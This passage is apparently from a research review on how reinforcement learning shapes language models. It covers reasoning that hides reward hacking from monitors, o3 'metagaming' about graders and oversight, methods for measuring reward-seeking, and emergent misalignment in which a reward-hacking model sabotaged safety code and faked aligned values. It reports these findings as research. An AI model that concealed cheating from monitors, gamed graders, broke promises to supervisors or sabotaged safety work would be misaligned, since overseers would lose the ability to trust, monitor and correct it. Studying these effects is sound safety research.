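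Even then, the reasoning would probably still reveal a harmful act that needed planning. Developers would mainly lose early evidence of a bad goal that the model had not yet acted on. Baker and colleagues propose a standard under which a thought matters only once it affects an action, so by that standard the loss is minor. But it could be serious for a developer who wants to know whether a model is safe to release.

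There is less public evidence about Anthropic's models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Claude models put noticeably less of their thinking into their written reasoning than OpenAI's models do. He thinks spillover contributed more to this than the accidents did. In his view, Claude models don't separate reasoning from output very clearly and sometimes do their thinking in the output, so ordinary rewards for good output also shape how they think.

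### Why Google found an effect and OpenAI did not

The results from Google and OpenAI look contradictory, but the graders were doing different things. Google's penalty targeted shortcuts, so writing about a shortcut directly lowered the reward. OpenAI's graders could see the reasoning, but their scores hardly depended on it. As a rough guide, the average pressure on the model to stop mentioning something is

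(share of episodes in which the grader sees the reasoning) × (share of those with the behavior) × (reward lost by mentioning it)

Suppose a small run exposes the reasoning in every episode, the model cheats in 30% of them, and it loses half a point each time it admits to cheating. The pressure is 1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. In Redwood's hypothetical case, where the model loses a full point each time, the pressure is 0.015 × 0.001 × 1 = 0.000015, or one ten-thousandth as much.

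But a large training run can make up for weak pressure. Redwood's reviewer considers it plausible that even a tiny fraction of the reinforcement learning in a leading model exceeds all the training in most experiments on this question. A weak KL penalty also gives little protection. R1-Zero used β = 0.001. If training reaches the optimum at that value, a response whose average reward is only 0.005 higher than another's has its odds relative to the other multiplied by exp(5), or about 148. Whether a real run gets that far for a rare behavior is an open question, which is why Redwood could not rule out harm by calculation.

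The companies also measured different things. Google checked whether the model still mentioned the behavior that the penalty targeted. OpenAI's monitorability score averages over many behaviors, most of which the graders had no reason to punish. This difference can matter a lot, as Guan and colleagues found when they trained a model about the size of o4-mini with a penalty for discussing three topics in its reasoning, including reward hacking. Of their 13 evaluations, only the one with impossible coding tasks showed a decline, and it was small. They suspect that the penalty seldom applied because the topics seldom came up in training, but in Google's run the model hacked often enough for the penalty to have an effect.

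Guan and colleagues suggest that accidental pressure on a model's reasoning about one subject may leave the rest intact. This is plausible but not guaranteed, since a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned not to mention its cheating also left it out on tasks it had never trained on. The effect also depends on the kind of task. Greenblatt expects training against the reasoning to mainly change what a model mentions when it doesn't have to, and to have much less effect on its ability to solve problems without writing out the steps. If so, a shortcut that takes one line of code would be the easiest thing for a model to leave out of its reasoning.

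These differences are enough to reconcile the two results, although nobody has varied them one at a time in a large model. OpenAI's evidence makes a broad loss of monitorability unlikely in the affected models. Google's result is a good reason to test separately for each behavior that a grader might have penalized.

### Reasoning that people endorse

The experiments are also relevant to an older hope that step rewards would make models safer as well as more accurate. Lightman and colleagues, who compared step and outcome rewards in 2023, expected this safety benefit because step rewards train a model to follow reasoning that people endorse. Ought, a research organization, had gone further and described such supervision as "safety by construction". The idea is that if people approve every step, the model should reach its answers for approved reasons.

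Baker and colleagues point out that including a monitor's judgment of the reasoning in the reward is a form of process supervision. In their experiment, it made the reasoning less informative. People would have endorsed most of what the trained model wrote. The model discussed the bug, considered repairs and planned to check its work, but readers could no longer use this text to predict what it would do next.

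This doesn't refute the hope for mathematics, because a model that needs valid steps to reach the answer can't simply leave them out. Uesato and colleagues found fewer faulty steps behind correct answers when a reward model trained to recognize good steps selected the solutions. A model penalized for a confession, by contrast, can leave the confession out and still do the task equally well. Even in mathematics, though, small models have learned to exploit step scorers.

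Process rewards can therefore make reasoning more correct without making it more informative about the model, and the two goals can conflict. Once a grader rewards certain statements, their presence in the reasoning is weaker evidence about the model, because it may write them for the reward. Baker and colleagues recommend against putting strong optimization pressure on the reasoning, even if the resulting model is somewhat less capable or more expensive to run. If users need to see the reasoning, a separate model can summarize it for them, so the original doesn't have to be presentable. Baker and colleagues also suggest applying process supervision to only part of the chain of thought and leaving the rest free for monitoring. The spillover experiments suggest that this would need testing, since the same parameters would produce both parts.

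## Does reward training make models reason about their grader?

Reward training can make models reason about their grader, but it doesn't always. While OpenAI was training o3 to be more capable, the model wrote more and more about how a grader might score its work, and its behavior came to depend more on what it believed the grader rewarded. A similar test on Olmo 3, an open model, showed no such effect. This matters beyond the training tasks because, in some experiments, a model that learned to cheat on its tests also began to misbehave in other ways.

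### Why the reward can't tell the difference

Suppose a user asks for a function that sorts a list, and a program tests the result. One model writes a correct function because the user wants one. Another works out what the tests check and writes whatever will pass. If the tests are good, both write the same function and earn the same reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls the second model a reward-seeker, because it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The definition includes models that seek approval for its own sake and models that seek it to protect another goal, for example because a low score might lead developers to modify them.

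Training favors neither model when the grader is always right, but it favors the reward-seeker when the grader is sometimes wrong. Suppose the tests reward the wrong thing on 2% of tasks. A model that always does what the user wants then earns an average reward of 0.98, while a perfect reward-seeker earns 1. If we treat each strategy as a single response in the formula for the optimal policy, a β of 0.01 multiplies the reward-seeker's relative odds by exp(0.02/0.01), or about 7.4.

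Developers can often correct a wrong goal by adding tasks on which it fails. In one example, an agent in a video game earned its reward by collecting a coin that always lay at the right end of the level, and it learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin around in training would make running right a losing strategy. This may not work on a reward-seeker, because a reward-seeker looks for whatever the grader rewards in the new tasks too.

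*Physics of RL*, which studies a simplified mathematical model, suggests that more varied training might even encourage reward-seeking. If a trick works on only one of 100 task types, training reinforces it only when that type comes up, but every type can reinforce the habit of working out what the grader rewards. In the simplified model, this habit can win out over such tricks even if it is very rare at first, provided the tasks are varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability requires multiplying the variety by roughly the same factor. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward is a simple goal, and that a model pursuing it directly doesn't need to reason about how a high score would serve some other aim.

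A model does not have to think about reward to earn it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same research, gives the example of a model that marks every difficult test to be skipped. This is reward hacking, but it could be a narrow habit that involves no thought about the grader. Conversely, a model that does seek reward may never hack anything if its grader is good.

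### Metagaming in o3

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya (March 2026), uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that is not part of the scenario in the prompt. In tabletop games, the word means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. In one of the paper's examples, the instructions prohibited using code for intermediate calculations. The model considered using it anyway, noted that a monitor would see the code run, and decided to comply. In another, the model was given an impossible programming task and considered whether hidden tests would catch its workaround.

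A model can be reasoning about its grader even if it is wrong about the grader or has no clear view of whether it is in training or in a test. In one chain of thought, the model called the same situation both "the evaluation" and "the training environment".

Schoen and Nitishinskaya tracked metagaming over part of o3's reinforcement learning, before the model had any safety training. On alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the share of responses that mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The training included no alignment tests. On tests of engineering skill, the model never said it was in an alignment test, but metagaming in the broader sense also increased.

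Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase in metagaming, although it gives a model more room to mention anything. In a test where the model could falsify a log to avoid a penalty, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same. Incentives mattered more than length. In a question-answering test, researchers told the model in the prompt that scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment. As training progressed, the model reasoned more and more about being in an evaluation. This increase did not occur when the researchers changed the prompt so that scoring *below* the threshold would block deployment, even though they still told the model it was being evaluated.

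Metagaming sometimes increased without behavior getting worse. In a test where the model could misreport its answers to a safety board, it reasoned more about oversight as training went on, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started. The model also searched its environment for a grader more often, so its actions changed as well as its written reasoning.

Its vocabulary also changed, with words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" increasingly referring to whoever or whatever was grading. The researchers found these terms only by reading extensively. A monitor that searched for "reward" or "grader" would have missed them.

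Later safety training had very different effects on different tests. On the impossible programming task, metagaming barely fell, from 62.1% of responses at the end of capability training to 58.3% in the released o3. On the question-answering test it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. On the log test it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, while misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model thought about the grader less on the log test or had learned to leave those thoughts out of its reasoning, as models in the previous section left out their hacks.

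Metagaming is rare in ordinary use. Manual review confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies.

### Changing what the model believes

Counting remarks about the grader is a poor measure of reward-seeking. A model can act on its beliefs about the grader without writing them down, or write about the grader and then ignore it. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore measured whether changing those beliefs changes what the model does:

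1. They choose two options that exclude each other. In Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with a for-loop or with a one-line expression called a list comprehension.
2. They generate papers, news articles and textbook passages in which the grader rewards comprehensions while another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers for-loops.
3. They fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
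4. They give both copies the same tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions.

The measure is the difference between the two copies:

grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f)

f is the feature, such as comprehensions, and ¬f is its opposite. G is what the model believes the grader prefers, and D is what it believes the other party prefers. If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that always followed the other party's preference would have a gap of −100 points.

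The second copy is essential because a single copy might write more comprehensions after reading so much about them, or because it inferred that users like them too. The subtraction removes any effect that is the same in both copies, and having another party prefer the opposite makes the model choose between the two preferences.

Stating the preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model may not take them at face value. When Højmark and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.5, the model treated the conflict between user and grader as a test and wrote the code in the user's style. Some of the instilled beliefs, such as a rule from OpenAI's leadership about for-loops, are also so implausible that a model might not believe them from a prompt.

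### What happened over the course of training

The researchers applied this method to several checkpoints (saved versions) of o3 from the same stage of capability training. They used three features of coding style and averaged the results over 14 coding tests. The gap in the grader's favor grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. In conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as between users and a fictional European regulation, the gap stayed small and changed comparatively little. This difference makes it less likely that the gap in the grader's favor grew only because later checkpoints had learned the documents better.

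A second experiment was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it could not finish its task without the tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
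|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had already broken its promise about as often before the fine-tuning, so the documents did not teach it to lie. One copy broke its promise only 9% of the time, even though its documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. Its honesty depended on the grader, so it might not last where the model expected no grading. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often after fine-tuning on either set of documents, probably because both sets dwell on honesty.

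Højmark and colleagues also tested models whose tendencies they already knew something about. Redwood Research had separately trained a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to hack its rewards. This version's average gap for comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. A version of Kimi K2.5 with similar training changed much less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned to hack less thoroughly. These results suggest that the method detects a real tendency, and perhaps that learning to hack makes a model attend more to its grader in general.

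### Doubts about the measurement

The most direct challenge so far is a failed replication. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) ran the procedure on Olmo 3, whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after its training on verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. OpenAI's training was probably much longer and more varied than Olmo's, which would fit the argument from *Physics of RL*, but a single null result can't confirm that explanation. The replication still shows that a trend in one company's model may not hold for reinforcement learning in general.

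The validation results were also mixed. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favored the party it had been trained to please. But on three of the four coding tests, the version trained to please users was roughly neutral between user and grader or leaned slightly toward the grader. The original model already leaned toward the grader, so this training may have been too weak to reverse that. The method may also be somewhat biased toward the grader. A constant bias would affect the size of any single gap more than the trend across checkpoints.

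A capable model might follow the grader over the company's leadership partly because the grader's preference is more believable. A grader could plausibly check for list comprehensions, but a company's leadership is unlikely to care about them. This objection applies less to the honesty experiment, since developers do want honest models.

Finally, the o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so their scores don't describe the model that OpenAI released. The paper's transcripts are also hand-picked, so its overall figures are more informative. In one transcript, a user asks for a random odd number, a stray block of data suggests that a grader rewards even ones, and the model returns 4. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but aimed their final actions at it in 39% to 42%, so some models evidently target a grader without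 writing about it.

Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor that reads the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. In tests for the Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 report, Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with this awareness. The model's reward fell, but its behavior changed mostly in superficial ways, such as showing fewer of the stylistic and presentational habits that graders like, and misaligned behavior did not seriously increase. This is some evidence that expecting a grade is not the only reason those models behave well.

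### When cheating spreads

A model that learns to cheat its grader may also learn broader lessons about how to behave. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known evidence for this in November 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Through either synthetic documents or its prompt, they taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the program early with a code that counts as success. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that were vulnerable to these tricks.

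The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to do things that training had not rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' values. When it worked as a coding agent on a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

The other misbehavior rose sharply only when the model began to use the tricks in training, so reading about them does not explain the rise. Preventing the cheating also prevented the other misbehavior. However, the researchers had told the model how to cheat and had chosen tasks where cheating worked. The experiment shows that reward hacking can lead to other misbehavior, but not how often it does in ordinary training.

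After standard safety training with chat prompts, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved as an agent. More varied safety training worked better. So did inoculation prompting, which tells the model during reinforcement learning that cheating is acceptable. With this prompt, the model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but its misbehavior elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. A likely reason is that cheating with permission is not disobedience, so reinforcing it doesn't also reinforce a general disregard for what people want. However, Højmark and colleagues cite later research in which inoculation prompting still led to undesirable behavior.

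OpenAI ran some of Anthropic's tests on o3 during its capability training and found no misaligned answers, even though the model did a lot of metagaming. Successful reward hacking had remained very rare in that part of the training. This suggests that the misbehavior spreads when a model is rewarded for cheating, and that reasoning about the grader is not enough to cause it. But the two companies used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

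If rewarded cheating is the cause, developers need to keep it from shaping the model even when they can't detect every case. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026) addresses monitors that make systematic errors. If developers penalize or discard the responses such a monitor flags, the model can still learn the hacks the monitor misses. Cloud's method, GRAFT, keeps the flagged responses but lets them update only a set of extra parameters, which developers remove after training. The monitor doesn't affect the reward, so training doesn't reward the model for evading it.

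In models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters, removing the extra parameters reduced or eliminated the hacking and kept the improvement on the intended tasks. In a larger test, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned from leading models' transcripts without picking up the hacks in them.

### When good behavior spreads

Reward can also spread behavior that developers want. In June 2026, OpenAI reported on a study, led by Akshay Jagadeesh and Karan Singhal, of training with realistic conversations designed to bring out beneficial traits, including honesty, openness to correction, fairness, and the ability to explain one's own thinking. Each conversation tested a trait under pressure, for example when it conflicted with another incentive. The conversations covered topics including health, education, law, and engineering.

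The researchers mixed a small amount of this material into a broader reinforcement learning run and compared the result with a model trained with the same amount of computation but without the material. According to the news report *OpenAI Trains AI To Stay Honest, And The Effect Spreads Everywhere*, the model trained with it did better on 44 of 53 tests, including tests of deception, reward hacking and harmful advice. Training on health conversations alone also improved scores on unrelated tests.

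OpenAI has not published its training data, but *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results with different data. Samyani and Jozdien trained GPT-OSS-20B with GRPO for 100 steps, using 32 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt, or 51,200 responses in all. The model improved on subjects outside its training and on general alignment tests, and it became harder to corrupt with instructions to play a harmful character. Two other models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small, improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their data were not good enough to help these models and that the newer models had less room to improve.

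The model may have made these gains by becoming more honest or by getting better at recognizing what a grader of honesty rewards. Either change would raise its scores on alignment tests, including tests in unfamiliar subjects. The harmful-character test is a little more informative because the prompt pushes the model away from the trained behavior, but a model seeking reward could still guess that a grader would reward it for resisting. Højmark and colleagues' method could distinguish the two explanations, because a model that has become more honest should stay honest even after reading documents in which the grader rewards lying.

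### Measuring the pressure on a trait

Most explanations of why a trait spreads in training are still informal arguments. On December 3, 2026, researchers at Apollo Research, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduced Trait Selection Decomposition in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It is a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and the team verified it empirically across several reinforcement learning setups and models. They aim to find the pressure behind a misaligned trait so that developers can remove that pressure instead of penalizing the trait itself.

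The formula for the optimal policy gives a simple measure of such a pressure. Let p be the share of responses to a prompt that have the trait, such as a mention of the grader. As the KL penalty weakens and 1/β grows, p changes at the rate

dp/d(1/β) = p · (1 − p) · (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

The right-hand side is the covariance between having the trait and earning reward. If the reward is a sum of several parts, the covariance splits into one term for each part. Suppose responses that mention the grader score 0.12 higher for correctness and 0.02 lower for format. Their net advantage is 0.10, and only the correctness reward makes the trait more common, so changing the format reward would do little to stop it from spreading.

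With a KL penalty as weak as R1-Zero's, a trait could spread from 2% to about 20% of responses if responses with it earned only 0.0025 more reward on average. A difference that small is hard to observe directly. If individual rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5 and 2% of responses have the trait, researchers would need about 8 million responses before the difference was twice its standard error.

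This simple formula also treats each prompt separately, so it can't explain why o3 became more aware of alignment tests, an effect that must have come from training on other tasks.
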